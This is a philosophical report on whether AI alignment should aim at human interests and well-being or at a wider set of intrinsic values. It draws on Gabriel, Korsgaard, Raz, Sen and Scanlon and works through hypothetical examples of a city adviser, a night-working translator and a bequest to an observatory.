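# Intrinsic values and human interests as targets for AI alignment

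## Interests, values and what it means to value something for its own sake

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. The technical part is getting a system to act reliably on a goal or principle, and the normative part is choosing that goal or principle. One answer to the normative question is that AI should serve human interests, meaning what is good for people. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026), a paper by researchers from several universities and from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, supports this idea and includes "human flourishing" in its full title. Critics reply that people also care about justice, compassion, beauty and truth for their own sake, and that an account based on interests either reduces these to one kind of good or leaves them out.

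A city has money for one project and an AI adviser to help it choose. It can open clinics in a district that has no doctor. It can pay for judges and defence lawyers in a court where poor defendants wait months for a hearing. Or it can repair a little-visited old library with a painted ceiling and a roof that will not last another winter. If the adviser counts years of healthy life, the clinics will probably rank first. Some residents would still choose the court, even if they were told that it helps fewer people, because they think the city owes defendants a fair hearing. Others would hate to lose the library even though they have never been inside. Before the adviser can rank the projects, someone has to decide what the ranking should be based on.

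### Six possible targets

The usual definition of alignment does not settle it. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, points out that talk of "human intentions or values" leaves open both what the target is and whose values count. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, ask whether anyone can align AI systems to human values at all, given that nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model in advance. The most useful map of the options is older. The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separated six things that an AI system could conform to:

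- Instructions: the system does what a person tells it to do.
- Expressed intentions: it does what the person meant.
- Revealed preferences: it does what the person's behaviour shows that they prefer.
- Informed preferences: it does what the person would want if they were rational and well informed.
- Interests, or well-being: it does what is best for the person, objectively speaking.
- Values: it does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or the society defines that.

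In the city example, these targets can favour different projects. If the council asks for a ranking by residents served per pound, a literal reading rules out the library and probably the court. The councillors may have meant only that they don't want to waste money, in which case the court is still an option. Residents' behaviour shows that they go to doctors and not to the library, but it shows little about courts, since most residents never stand trial. Gabriel notes that revealed preferences are informative only about choices people actually face. Residents who knew more about the court might want it more. An adviser aimed at interests has to work out which project would make residents' lives go best, and one aimed at values also has to consider whether the city is wronging the people in its cells.

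Gabriel wrote his list mainly with one person and one machine in mind. He thinks interests have much to recommend them as a target, chiefly that a system serving them would not help people harm themselves, but he judges them incomplete and turns to values. He uses "values" to mean, roughly, facts about what is good or bad and what ought to be promoted, though he grants that in practice a machine could follow only somebody's beliefs about those facts. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) uses the word in much the same way and gives well-being as an example of a value, alongside autonomy, justice, care and virtue. On that usage, interests are among the values, and the dispute is over whether an AI system needs any others.

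### Means, ends and where value comes from

Clinics might be worth paying for because they catch infections early. Early treatment is good because it keeps people healthy, and health is good, perhaps, because healthy people enjoy their lives more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) follows a similar chain of questions and concludes that it must end in something whose goodness does not derive from anything else. Such a thing has intrinsic value, which means it is good for its own sake. Early treatment has instrumental value, which is the value a thing has through its effects. G. E. Moore, the Cambridge philosopher who did most to bring the idea of intrinsic value into modern ethics, proposed testing for it by imagining the thing existing entirely alone and asking whether its existence would still be good.

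Moore's test conflates two distinctions that Christine Korsgaard (1996) separates in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983. The first is between ends, which people value for their own sake, and means, which they value for what they lead to. Korsgaard calls the goodness of ends final. The second distinction concerns where value comes from. A thing is intrinsically good, in her strict sense, if its value lies in itself, and extrinsically good if its value comes from another source. Philosophers had habitually opposed "intrinsic" to "instrumental", which takes one term from each distinction.

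The separation matters because some things seem to be good for their own sake in virtue of their relations to other things. Korsgaard's example is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which people prize for its own sake, but only because of its role in cooking and domestic life. Shelly Kagan's is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. *A Distinction in Value Intrinsic and For Its Own Sake* (1999) states the contested thesis that some final values are not intrinsic. The library could be an example, since a resident might value it for its own sake because generations of mill workers learned to read there, and feel nothing for a perfect replica in a theme park.

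Rae Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, accepts the two distinctions but revises them in two ways. A man who treasures his wedding ring because of his marriage values it neither for its own sake nor for its effects, so it must be possible to value a thing for the sake of something else without treating it as a tool. And penicillin was useful for thousands of years before anybody knew, so instrumental value is a way things have value as well as a way people value them. Her cases also show that how people value a thing may not match the kind of value it has. A miser values money for its own sake although it is only useful, and a schemer treats a person as a mere means although the person has intrinsic value.

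Most philosophers still use "intrinsic value" for what Korsgaard calls final value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does too, and it stays neutral on whether such value depends only on a thing's inner nature. The rest of this report uses the term in the same sense.

What Korsgaard's distinction does for the argument about interests is to block a short cut. The library's value may well depend on people, on their history in the building and their attachment to it. It doesn't follow that its value consists in some benefit to them. The word "interest" makes the slide easy, because to take an interest in something is to care about it, while for something to be in one's interest is for it to do one good. Langton quotes Korsgaard's reading of Kant, on which the value of some ends comes from the interest that people take in them. That is interest in the sense of caring. (Langton herself thinks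 that this reading gets both Kant and objectivity wrong.)

### Good for someone, and good

Saying that something is good for a person means that it benefits them, which is different from saying that it is simply good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with the example of John, whose health is good for him, and not merely as a means. If John is a villain, one can accept this and still deny that his being healthy is a good thing, or even think it a bad thing. The two judgments don't conflict, because they are about different kinds of goodness.

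Some philosophers deny that anything can be simply good. Peter Geach argued from grammar that things are only ever good relative to a kind. "This is a yellow bird" splits into "this is a bird" and "this is yellow", but "she is a good singer" does not split into "she is a singer" and "she is good". Judith Thomson defended a related view, that whatever is good is good in some particular way. Michael Zimmerman replied that Geach's tests are less clear-cut than they look, and that Moore's intrinsic goodness is itself a particular way of being good, a moral way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers the debate up to 2024 without resolving it.

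Korsgaard (2025) poses a more direct challenge on the question of AI and interests. In *The Natural History of the Good*, a book still in manuscript, she argues that everything good must be good for someone, and that this explains why it is good. If she is right, a critic cannot call the painted ceiling a good that benefits nobody, since there are no such goods. How much that would help a defender of interests depends on how broadly we read "good for". If it covers anything a person has reason to care about, then the resident who has never visited the library counts as having an interest in it, and the claim that AI should serve interests is much less definite than it sounded.

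### A sample list

William Frankena (1973) drew up one of the longest lists of things that people have thought good for their own sake in his short textbook *Ethics*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, the list includes life, consciousness and activity; health and strength; pleasure; happiness in its several forms; truth; knowledge, understanding and wisdom; beauty; aesthetic experience; the moral virtues; love and friendship; a just distribution of goods and evils; harmony in a person's own life; power and achievement; self-expression; freedom; peace and security; adventure; and a good reputation. Yudkowsky (2016) reproduced it in *William Frankena's list of terminal values* on the wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much early discussion of alignment took place.

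Much of Frankena's list is easy to read as a list of benefits. Health, pleasure, friendship and achievement are good for whoever has them. A just distribution is harder to place, because it is a fact about a whole group and it isn't obvious which member it benefits. Beauty could go either way, though Frankena locates it "in objects contemplated", which implies that someone is contemplating them. Compassion isn't named and would have to fall under the virtues or love. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes one conspicuous gap, the view that wilderness or an animal species has value of its own.

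It is also unclear whether justice belongs on a list of goods at all. Korsgaard puts the justice of actions, policies and institutions in one category, the goodness of objects, purposes and lives in another, and the moral worth of people's characters in a third. Frankena treats justice both as a good and as a principle of obligation. He includes a just distribution on his list, and his theory of what people ought to do has a principle of justice alongside a principle of beneficence. An adviser can weigh justice against clinics if it is a good, but doing so may be a mistake if justice is a requirement on how the city may act.

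### What is good for a person

Philosophers sort theories of well-being into three families.

Hedonism is the view that only pleasure is good for a person and only pain is bad for them. On this view, knowledge or friendship benefits someone only so far as it makes their experience more pleasant or less painful.

According to a desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want, or what they would want if they were informed. If a resident wants the library saved, she benefits when it is saved, and on the simplest versions of the theory she benefits even if she never finds out.

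Korsgaard's *The Human Good* quotes Derek Parfit's definition of an objective list theory, which holds that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they would want them. Parfit's examples include knowledge and the awareness of true beauty, so a resident could be worse off for losing a local library even if they never missed it.

The interests Gabriel has in mind are closest to an objective list. He observes that the most widespread accounts of well-being are multifaceted, and he writes of AI that would support "overall flourishing". Flourishing is well-being understood as a life that goes well in several respects.

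Welfarism is the view that the goodness of a state of affairs depends only on how well off the individuals in it are. If the residents' levels of well-being are w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, then the goodness of the outcome is a function W(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) of these levels alone. If everyone is as well off in one future as in another, the two futures are equally good, even if the library is standing in only one of them. Welfarism is not itself a theory of well-being, because it leaves open what well-being consists in. It also leaves open the shape of W. Classical utilitarians add the levels up, while some other welfarists give extra weight to the worst off.

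Someone can want AI to serve interests without being a welfarist. A doctor can attend to her patients' health because it is her job, without believing that health is all that matters. Similarly, a designer could build an AI adviser to consider only people's interests and leave justice and beauty to the council. This makes the interest-based account more modest and easier to defend, but its defenders must concede that the adviser's ranking is not yet a recommendation about what the city should do.

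### Three things that go by the name of pluralism

An objective list theorist is a pluralist about what is good for a person. Value pluralism is the view that what is good overall, not just good for someone, depends on several basic values that do not reduce to one. Neither position implies the other. A welfarist with a long objective list thinks that many things make a life go well, but that nothing matters except how well lives go. Conversely, a hedonist about well-being, who thinks pleasure is the only thing that benefits anyone, can be a pluralist about value if she also thinks a just world is better than an unjust one with the same amount of pleasure.

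Disagreement between people is different from pluralism about value. When Gabriel writes that we live in a pluralistic world, he means that people hold competing conceptions of value, and the research field known as pluralistic alignment is mostly about this disagreement. LaCroix calls it the "principals axis" of the alignment problem, principals being the people on whose behalf a system acts. The residents of a city could be pluralists about value without disagreeing, if they all thought that health, justice and beauty matter and agreed on how much. In a second city, everyone could be a hedonist and still disagree about which project would bring the most pleasure. A good voting procedure might settle the hedonists' dispute, but the first city has no dispute to settle, and its adviser would still have to choose between unlike goods.

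### Four versions of the flatness charge

The objection that interests are too flat a target for AI includes at least four complaints, and a reply to one often doesn't answer the others.

The most familiar objection to an AI adviser that serves people's interests is that it must convert every benefit into amounts of one thing, so that a year of schooling and a year without pain differ only in quantity. This is a fair objection to hedonism and to any theory that reduces well-being to a single score. It is much less clearly fair to objective list theories, which hold that the items on the list differ in kind. The standard reply, that interests have many dimensions, therefore addresses this objection. It does not address the remaining objections, which are not about what is good for each person.

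The next difficulty is how to distribute well-being between people. Suppose one plan leaves two residents at 10 units of well-being each and another leaves them at 19 and 1. The total is 20 either way, and even a perfect theory of what is good for each resident contains no rule for choosing between the plans. Gabriel likewise writes that the interest-based account needs a way to manage trade-offs between different people's claims. A welfarist can provide one by adding the square roots of the levels, which makes each extra unit count for less the better off a person already is. The equal plan then scores about 6.3 and the unequal one 5.4. Gabriel himself classes a principle of this kind, the interests of everyone with priority to the worst-off, under values rather than interests. Any such weighting still depends only on levels of well-being, so it treats a guilty prisoner and a framed one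 the same if they are equally miserable. The residents who want to fund the court think the difference between the two prisoners matters a great deal.

Other critics object that some goods benefit no one. Gabriel's example is the intrinsic value of the natural environment, and the library ceiling, once the last visitor has gone, would be another. He also mentions the welfare of animals and the claims of people not yet born, but animals have interests, and future people will too. A target confined to living humans leaves them out, but a defender of interests can readily include them by counting more individuals. That solution doesn't work for a forest valued apart from every creature in it, or a ceiling nobody will see again, because there are no more individuals to count.

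The last complaint is that an interest-based system could value the right things for the wrong reason. An adviser might rate friendship highly because people with friends live longer, or back the court because fair trials prevent riots. Its recommendations would look fine, but the practical worry is that they would hold only as long as the benefits did. An adviser that funds fair hearings to keep the streets calm has no reason to continue if hiring more police would do it for less. Gabriel and Ghazavi describe compassion in an AI system as a standing disposition, meaning what the system would do across many circumstances and not only in the case at hand. On that understanding, the reason behind a choice becomes visible when the benefits run out. A harder version of the complaint is that the system could act rightly in every circumstance and still have the wrong reasons. That seems a real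 fault between human beings, since people want their friends to care about them and not just behave as if they did, but it is much less obviously a fault in an adviser to a city council.

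## The case for AI that serves human interests

AI developers have relied mostly on preferences. A recommender system learns from what people click on, and a chatbot learns from which of two answers a human rater likes better. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a book-length study led from Google DeepMind, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) point out that a person can click on a link without benefiting from it. The case for aligning AI with human interests starts from this gap between what people choose and what benefits them.

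### The trouble with preferences

Gabriel finds several faults in revealed preferences. People want things that harm them because they don't know the effects, are addicted, or care far more about tonight than about next year. They also have preferences about how other people live, including what their neighbours do in private, and some of these are malicious. People also adapt their wants to their expectations. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that someone raised with few opportunities and little hope may accept deprivation more easily than someone luckier. In the city choosing between clinics, a court and a library, residents who have never had a doctor may have stopped asking for one. An adviser that counted requests might send the clinic to a richer district that already has two.

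Correcting people's preferences to remove the effects of ignorance and bad reasoning helps only a little. On David Hume's view of reason, which Gabriel cites, a man can be fully informed and perfectly logical and still want to ruin his brother. Other philosophers think it is also irrational to pursue worthless ends, such as spending one's life counting blades of grass at the cost of health and friendships. But they disagree about which ends are rational, and their opponents deny that ends can be rational or irrational at all.

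Interests are a better guide than wishes when people want to harm themselves, almost by definition. Gabriel is rightly cautious about malice, claiming only that a system that responds to everyone's interests is less likely to harm people. Suppose a man asks an assistant to help him humiliate a colleague. An assistant that serves interests would give his wish no weight of its own and would count the damage to her heavily against it. But he might still enjoy the humiliation, and philosophers disagree about whether that enjoyment is good for him. Bramble's encyclopedia entry *Welfarism* sets out two answers. Irwin Goldstein accepts that malicious pleasure benefits the person who feels it and holds that the badness lies in his character. Fred Feldman suggests that a pleasure may be worth less to a person when its object is ugly or false. If Goldstein is right and the assistant simply adds up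 benefits, the pleasure of a large enough crowd of gloating spectators could outweigh the colleague's suffering.

Aligning AI with people's interests solves the problem of adapted preferences if an objective list theory is right, since the poorer district benefits from having a doctor whether or not anyone there has asked for one. It may not solve the problem if hedonism is right, because people who have adapted to a bad situation can be fairly content with it. Gabriel does not say that interests solve the problem.

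### Agreement and evidence

Gabriel also argues that people disagree less about well-being than about what it is rational to want. Most accept that well-being has certain core elements, with some variation between times and places. A defender of interests could extend the comparison to morality, since people who will never agree about capital punishment can agree that hunger is bad for a child. But hunger is an easy case. Two parents may both think that health and education are good for their daughter and still disagree about whether she should sit her exams while she is ill. Agreement about the elements of well-being is useful, but an AI system also has to give each one the right weight.

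Another advantage is that researchers can study what makes lives go well. They can't observe well-being directly, so they ask people how satisfied they are or use indicators such as education and income. The results should be treated with caution, partly because, as Gabriel and colleagues note, money is easy to measure but often fails to bring satisfaction. They also cite a study of people near the end of life in which illness, which one might expect to matter most, accounted for only 20 per cent of the variation in reported well-being. Most measures also rest on correlations. Even if people who keep diaries are happier, an assistant may not make its users happier by getting them to keep diaries.

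Gabriel treats the idea that AI should not act against human interests as a rough boundary condition for its acceptable development and use, alongside safety requirements. This condition rules out some conduct but leaves open what a system should aim for. The well-being chapter of the 2024 study similarly holds that assistants should not harm their users' well-being, but stays neutral on whether they should try to raise it. Gabriel declines to make interests the whole target partly because serving someone's interests may involve theft or require punishing an innocent scapegoat.

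### Could anything be good without being good for someone?

A bolder defender of interests would say that human interests are the only thing to aim at. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz proposed the "humanistic principle", which holds that whatever is good or bad is ultimately so because of its actual or possible contribution to human life. The clinics are obviously good by this standard. A painted ceiling is good if people enjoy it, or could, or if living among such things makes their lives better.

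Raz's principle does not require anyone to measure these contributions on a single scale. Thomas Nagel, reviewing a later book of Raz's in the London Review of Books, describes him as a value pluralist, who holds that many incompatible ways of life are each good in their own terms. In *Understanding Good of a Kind and Good for in Terms of Reasons*, Scanlon (2023) notes with approval that Raz also rejected the idea that we must promote as much value as possible.

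Welfarism is broader than Raz's principle in one respect, because it counts every individual whose life can go well or badly, including animals. Bramble gives two main reasons for accepting it. The first is that it explains why many people feel that nothing would matter in a universe without sentient beings, since nobody there could be better or worse off. The second is that the most obvious goods, such as health, pleasure and the end of a conflict, seem good chiefly because they improve lives, while pain and injury seem bad chiefly because they make lives worse. Following L. W. Sumner's *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), Bramble finds it natural to suppose that all value works this way.

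That is an inference from most cases to every case, and critics think the exceptions are decisive. Heathwood (2010) explains why intuition can't easily settle the dispute. When someone gets something that is good for her, this is usually also a good thing, so people easily confuse the two. A welfarist can say that anyone who calls an unseen ceiling good is tacitly imagining a person looking at it. The critic can answer that the welfarist has mistaken two kinds of goodness for one because they so often occur together.

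The welfarist's best challenge to the critic is to ask why anyone should act on a value that benefits nobody. The council can justify the clinic by pointing to its patients, but if no one will ever enjoy the ceiling or be worse off without it, the council may only be able to say that the world is better with it. Scanlon doubts that this is a reason to act. In his view, reasons come from more specific features of things, not from their general goodness, and to call something good is just to say that it has features that provide such reasons.

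However, Scanlon's argument gives welfarists less support than they might hope for. He allows that the injustice of a practice can itself be a reason to change it, and that people can have reason to admire a thing as well as to produce more of it. Someone defending the painted ceiling can therefore cite the painting itself as the reason, without claiming that it improves the world.

Welfarists also have to explain why one person's welfare gives someone else a reason to act. Scanlon describes an argument by Donald Regan that people have reason to care about what happens in other people's lives only because it can be good or bad impartially. If Regan is right, the fact that an operation would be good for Maria does not by itself give Tom a reason to help pay for it. His reason depends on her recovery being good, period, and welfarists would then need the idea they found mysterious in the case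 of the ceiling. They could reply that goodness, period, is only the sum of what is good for each person, a proposal that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* describes as needing much more work to make precise. Or they could say that Maria's welfare gives Tom a reason directly and that this needs no further explanation. The second reply seems better, but it weakens the mystery argument, because the ceiling's defender can also claim a reason that needs no further explanation.

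In *Welfarism in moral theory*, Andrew Moore and Roger Crisp (1996) defend a version that concerns morality as a whole, on which the well-being of individuals matters and nothing else fundamentally matters morally. They argue that the objections of Regan, G. E. Moore, Charles Taylor and Sen all fail, though they also survey problems that remain. Aaron Smuts, a critic of welfarism, distinguishes the claim that welfare is the only intrinsic good from the claim that it is the only good relevant to morality. Someone designing an AI adviser could therefore grant that the unseen ceiling is good in itself and still deny that this gives a city any moral reason to spend money on it.

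Bramble discusses a problem that would matter a great deal for a powerful AI system. Suppose that everyone in some future generation decides not to have children, and all of them are happy with the decision. Many people think it would be terrible for humanity to end like this, but it is hard to say who would be worse off, since the living get what they want and nobody else will ever exist. A system devoted to the interests of the people alive at the time would have no reason to object. Some welfarists can object because they also count the well-being of people who would exist only under one of the options, but they then have to compare populations of different sizes. If they go by total well-being, for instance, they must prefer an enormous population of people whose lives are barely worth living to a smaller one in which everybody thrives.

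### Sacrificing people to a value

The practical argument for interests is easier to accept than welfarism. Bramble says that views which recognise values other than welfare can look fetishistic, and quotes a challenge from Keller's *Welfarism* (2009). Keller writes that a non-welfarist should hesitate when her view recommends making some people worse off for the sake of a value that in this case is "of no good to anyone". Suppose the power fails during a heatwave and the city's adviser controls the only spare generator. The generator can cool either a hospital ward or a painted ceiling that nobody will visit, whose paint will blister in the heat. If the adviser gives the painting enough weight for its own sake, it will cool the ceiling, and patients may die.

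The worry is greater with machines. Gabriel describes reinforcement learning systems, which learn to maximise a numerical reward, as very powerful optimisers, and such a system can do serious damage if its goal is slightly wrong. An adviser that aimed at people's interests would at least have to count a patient's death as a failure, while one whose goal had no connection to anyone's welfare would not.

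But this is mostly an objection to giving the ceiling too much weight. Most people who think nature has intrinsic value still put people first, according to *Near-Utilitarian Alternatives*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism. They would accept small losses of well-being for large environmental gains, but they would save people before trees in a wildfire. Gabriel adds that optimising exclusively for almost any measure could be bad for people, and this would apply to a measure of their interests too. For example, an adviser that maximised patients' reported contentment might have them all sedated. So the generator case supports his boundary condition, that AI should not harm people, much better than it supports the claim that only well-being has value.

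### An all-night work habit

A freelance translator asks her AI assistant to help her work until four in the morning, five nights a week. She wants it to silence her messages, order coffee and accept any job that will fill the hours.

An assistant that follows instructions accepts jobs for a user on a night when she has a fever, because she told it to accept any job. It also silences a message from her sister, who is in hospital.

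Suppose a woman takes night work whenever it comes up, ignores reminders to go to bed and watches short videos at two in the morning. An assistant that follows her revealed preferences would find her more night work and more videos. But her behaviour does not show whether she works nights because she likes the quiet or because she is afraid of running out of money. Gabriel and colleagues warn that assistants limited to revealed preferences may satisfy short-term goals at the expense of long-term well-being, especially where a company profits from the short-term gratification. An assistant that followed her informed preferences would try to work out what she would want if she knew what her late nights were doing to her. She might want to stop, or she might decide that a year of bad sleep is worth it to pay off her debts.

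An assistant that serves her interests has to find out more before recommending anything. If she sleeps soundly from five until one, the only harm may be that she never sees her friends. If she gets up at eight to take her son to school, she is sleeping less than four hours. Gabriel and colleagues list poor sleep among the causes of long-term chronic illness, so in that case the assistant should tell her that the arrangement is bad for her. It might then help her meet this week's deadline and suggest that she raise her rates and take fewer jobs.

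What the AI suggests will also depend on the theory of well-being behind it. A hedonist would consider how the user feels at night and how tired she is the next day. Some desire theorists give priority to what she wants for her life as a whole, so a lifelong ambition to translate a particular novel might justify some very bad months. An objective list theorist would consider her health, friendships and achievements, and would need some way of weighing them. In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues proposed that AI assistants should be helpful, honest and harmless. They based this influential framework on human interests, so that honesty matters because it helps people and prevents harm. Gabriel and colleagues criticise the framework for not defining "interest", even though the things that make a life go well can conflict within a single person.

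The assistant may also need data from her watch to judge how she is sleeping, which raises privacy questions. If it then tries to maximise the hours she spends in bed, she may lie awake worrying about her deadlines.

### The paternalism objection

The translator may feel that the assistant had no business giving her advice about her life when she asked for help with her work. Paternalism is interfering with someone's choices for her own good, and an interest-based account seems to invite it because it separates what is good for her from what she wants. Objective list theories are especially open to this objection. Gabriel and colleagues ask who gets to decide what goes on the list, and whether it is permissible to set aside a person's preferences because they don't match it. A single company's answers to these questions could affect millions of people who use the same assistant.

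The usual reply is that autonomy, meaning control over one's own life, is itself one of a person's interests. Gabriel includes it among the elements of well-being, along with health, education and social relationships. Self-determination theory, which Gabriel and colleagues discuss, offers some support from psychology. It holds that neglecting autonomy, competence or relatedness may damage a person's well-being. If the assistant locked the translator's laptop at midnight, it would therefore harm one of her interests to protect another.

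Raz gives autonomy a more central place than this. Wall explains in *The legacy of Joseph Raz* that Raz tried to combine liberalism with perfectionism, the view that the state has a duty to promote the good of its subjects. This is difficult because liberals have usually wanted the state to stay neutral about how people should live. The two are easier to combine if a person's good consists largely in what she does for herself. Raz (2004) argues in *The role of well-being* that well-being consists in the wholehearted and successful pursuit of valuable relationships and goals. An assistant can't pursue a goal wholeheartedly on the translator's behalf, and if she gives up night work only because her laptop is locked, she may not be pursuing anything. Makris defends Raz on similar grounds in *Perfectionism in Two Liberalisms*, arguing that he makes autonomy central to human flourishing without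 strong paternalism.

Gabriel and colleagues sensibly propose that assistants could offer users several plans, each balancing the user's goals differently, and let them choose. On Nagel's reading of Raz, a way of life gains much of its value from being freely chosen or accepted by someone who had alternatives. If acceptance is enough, the translator does not have to work out a better schedule herself. The assistant can draft three, including one that keeps her nights as they are, and she can pick one.

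This reply is limited because, if autonomy is one interest among several, the others can outweigh it. Suppose the assistant values her control over her working hours at 5 and a month of proper sleep at 8. If it can secure the sleep only by locking the laptop, it should lock the laptop. Its designers could raise the first number to 10, but her freedom would still depend on a number they chose. People who object to paternalism usually mean that the decision is theirs even if they are wrong about what is good for them. That is a claim about who has the right to decide, and Gabriel describes rights as claims that can't simply be added up in this way.

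Raz's account has a different gap. Holtzapffel (2020), in *The Place of Autonomy in Joseph Raz's Liberal perfectionism*, explains that Raz means "valuable autonomy", which is autonomy limited by valuable goods. This protects the translator, because translating novels is worthwhile, but it may not protect a man who spends his nights playing online slot machines. If his gambling is worthless, choosing it does not make it better, and the case for leaving him alone has to rest on something else, such as the humiliation of being overruled by his own software.

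How much this matters depends on what the assistant controls. If it declines to book a fifth all-nighter, the translator can book it herself. But if it also runs her calendar, email and bank account, declining is not very different from stopping her.

Her agreement may not settle the question either. Gabriel and colleagues warn that assistants may shape what their users come to want, and that it can be hard to tell whether an assistant has improved a user's life or the user has merely adapted to the assistant. After the assistant has gently suggested a schedule for a year, the translator might sincerely prefer it. Part of the case for serving interests was that people's preferences adapt to their circumstances, which for her now include the assistant.

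## The case that people value more than their interests

An AI assistant that judged a translator's interests perfectly could still miss much of what she cares about. She may think that a neglected novel deserves English readers, and stay up all night translating it even though she knows sleep would do her more good. Pluralists think cases like this show that people have reasons to act that don't come from their own well-being, and that a system built to serve only their well-being would misunderstand them.

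### Sympathy, commitment and agency

Many economists treat a person's choices as a measure of how well off she is. They say that the option she picks has more utility for her, and then they treat utility as benefit. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, objects that this "confounds choosing with benefiting". What people choose depends on their motives, and his examples include national pride, the glory of one's football team and the benefit of one's great aunt. Someone who fails to achieve such an aim will probably be disappointed, and that does make her worse off. But Sen argues that the strength of her desire is a poor measure of how much worse off she is, because she wasn't aiming to avoid disappointment.

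Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, attacked the economists' model of rational choice by separating three motives. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, list them as narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. Sympathy is concern for others that directly affects one's own welfare. Commitment is a readiness to act for others, or for a principle, that doesn't depend on such an effect. Suppose two people each give £50 to a fund for prisoners who have had no trial. The first has been lying awake thinking about the prisoners, so their release would make her life a little better. The second sleeps well but gives because he thinks it is wrong to lock people up without a trial, and he would give the same amount if he knew he would never learn what happened to them.

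Sen later accepted that a theory on which people always pursue their own interests could be extended to cover sympathy, but commitment is harder to fit. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that the two differ in the person's reason for acting, not in the welfare she expects to get. How the two donors feel afterwards therefore doesn't distinguish them, since the second may feel good about giving and still have acted from commitment.

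In his Dewey Lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom* (1985), Sen distinguishes two perspectives on a person, well-being and agency, and holds that neither can subsume the other. Well-being concerns how her life is going for her, while agency concerns how far she achieves the things she has reason to value, whether or not they benefit her. A woman on hunger strike is doing very badly in terms of well-being but may be doing well in terms of agency. An AI adviser that tracked only well-being would count her strike purely as a loss.

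Sen also separates valuing from desiring. A person can want a cigarette without placing any value on smoking it. And "I want this because I value it" makes sense as an explanation, while "I value this because I want it" is baffling. So a commitment is more than a strong preference about somebody else.

### A gift to an observatory

A retired bus driver has £90,000 in savings and a cold house. She could easily afford a new boiler, but she wears a coat indoors for her last three winters and leaves all the money to a small public observatory, which will open two years after her death. She wants the children in her town to see Saturn through a proper telescope, and she doesn't want her name on the door.

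It is hard to say whether the gift serves her interest. A hedonist can count the pleasure she takes in planning it and subtract the three cold winters, but the opening itself adds nothing. On this view, she is no worse off if the trustees steal the money after her funeral. On the simplest desire theory, the opening does benefit her because she wanted it, even though she is dead by then.

In *The Status of Well-Being*, Scanlon (1996) argues that the simplest desire theory counts far too many things as contributing to well-being. People can have desires about almost anything, including the chemical composition of a distant star, and it would be odd to say that someone's life goes better because the star contains the elements she hoped for. He makes an exception for an astronomer who has spent her life on a theory that the star's composition would confirm. He suggests that what matters is success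 in a person's rational aims, meaning aims that she has and has no good reason to give up. On this view, whether the observatory's opening benefits the bus driver probably depends on her past. Its opening is a success in her life if she campaigned for it for twenty years, but her case looks more like that of the star if she found the observatory in a list of charities the week before she signed her will.

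Others would define a person's interests more narrowly. Scanlon cites Shelly Kagan's idea that something benefits a person only if it changes her body or mind, which rules out anything that happens after she dies. Kagan adds that, if so, being well off may be different from having a life that goes well. In *Welfare and Rational Care*, Darwall (2002) argues that a person's good is different from what she values, even when she values it rationally. He explains the difference in terms of caring for someone, which is wanting her good for its own sake. The bus driver's niece, who loves her, may want her to fix the boiler and also agree that the observatory is a good thing to pay for.

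The bus driver can decide without settling any of this. Her reason for giving is the children and the telescope. If a philosopher convinced her that the observatory's opening would do her no good, she would have no reason to change her will. She would also refuse an offer to spend the money on her heating and trick her into believing that the observatory was certain to open, even though she would be warmer and just as happy.

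Scanlon argues that well-being has surprisingly little role in a rational person's thinking about her own life. Philosophers commonly suppose that a single notion of well-being has three roles: guiding a person's own decisions, at least where nobody else is involved; guiding what a friend or parent should promote for her; and providing a measure of how people fare for use in moral argument. They usually take the first role to be the basic one. Scanlon denies that a single notion fills all three, and he thinks the first role hardly exists. He accepts that people have reason to care about health, friendship and success, but he thinks the further thought that these would raise their well-being adds little.

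His account of rational aims supports this. Success in an aim makes a person's life better only if the aim was worth having, and the prospect of success is not generally a good reason to adopt an aim. If it were, everyone should take up as many easy projects as possible. So the bus driver needs some other reason to want the observatory before its opening can count as a success for her. Scanlon (1998), in *What we owe to each other*, makes the claim part of a larger theory of right and wrong, in which desires do not provide reasons either.

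People do sometimes ask whether they are neglecting their own good, and a man torn between his job and his children may wonder how his life is going as a whole. Scanlon's claim seems too strong for those cases, although even there the man will soon be thinking about particular things, such as sleep or his daughter's school play. A different objection, from *Contractualism, Personal Values, and Well-Being* (2014), is that Scanlon cannot clearly separate well-being from the other things a person values personally if well-being is whatever is intrinsically good for her, as philosophers commonly understand it. The paper suggests that an account like Darwall's might do better. The pluralist therefore needs a fairly narrow notion of well-being and a reason to accept it.

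### If everything counted as an interest

A defender of interests could define them much more broadly, to include everything a person cares about. The observatory would then be in the bus driver's interest by definition.

Derek Parfit's example of the stranger on the train, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), makes the wide notion of interests hard to believe. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has what seems to be a fatal disease, sympathizing with him, and strongly wanting him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit hearing of it. On the wide notion, the recovery improves Parfit's own life. Counting only well-informed desires doesn't solve the problem. Scanlon gives a variation in which he admires a woman for her struggle and sacrifice and wants her to succeed, and learning more about her would only strengthen this desire. He says that if he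 has no other connection with her, her fate makes no difference to the quality of his life.

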